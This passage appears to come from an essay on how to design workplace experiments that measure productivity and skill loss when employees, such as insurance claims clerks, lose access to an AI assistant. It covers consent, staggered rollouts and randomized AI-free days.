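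Lost output could cost the insurer more. If the habit has a net benefit of 2 claims a day, a clerk who holds off for six months settles about 250 fewer claims, and the 500 light users who hold off settle about 125,000 fewer in total. If the habit has no net benefit, the insurer loses no output.

Employees may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer runs, so an outside team should handle consent, and managers should not learn who declined or how anyone scored. The insurer should protect the bonuses of clerks who lose access to the assistant and let them leave the trial without penalty, as Oh and colleagues did for their participants. Light users who hold off on using it should get the assistant when the trial ends. Where mistakes could injure someone, as in medicine, simulated cases are safer than removing a useful tool from real work.

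### Cheaper versions

The least disruptive option is to add a test to a rollout that a company is already planning. Bloom and Moore (2026), in *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning*, are studying a large technology firm that randomly gave some sales and support staff AI tools in 2024 and 2025, and gave them to the rest several quarters later. If such a firm gave both groups an unaided test on the last day before the general rollout, the difference in scores would estimate how much the on–off gap overstates the productivity gain. For this test, nobody would have to give up AI for more than a few hours. To separate temporary from lasting losses, the firm would need to retest some early users after four weeks without AI. The later group must also have avoided AI elsewhere, which is harder to arrange now that more than half of American adults use it.

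Companies that introduce AI in stages don't always randomize the order. In *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, a year-long experiment described in the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*, a company gave 138 customer service agents access on many different dates. In the appendix to *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats*, the researchers check whether the agents' characteristics predicted when they got access. If they had, early and late users might have differed from the start.

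Researchers interested only in the temporary loss could recruit just the habitual users. Three groups of 45 would be enough to detect a loss of 1.5 claims, although they would reveal little about a small lasting loss.

Scheduled days without AI are even less burdensome. Jia and Shan (2025), in *AI-Assisted Service Work*, propose a six-month experiment in which 300 customer service staff have full, partial or no AI assistance, with "AI-free" days as a possible protection against losing skill. With 100 people in each group, the experiment could detect an effect size (d) of 0.4. In medicine, Greengrass suggests that clinicians periodically handle cases without AI to measure their own ability. The cases handled with and without AI must be comparable, because people tend to ask for more help with difficult ones.

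A company should choose the days without the assistant at random and announce them only that morning, so that clerks can't save easy claims for them. It should also vary how many of these days run in a row. If clerks do better on the third consecutive day than on the first, they may be recovering from a withdrawal effect or getting back into practice. Frequent days without the assistant also keep clerks in practice, so a company that schedules one every week may prevent the loss it is trying to measure. Randomly assigning some teams one such day every week and others one every three months would show whether the extra practice helps.
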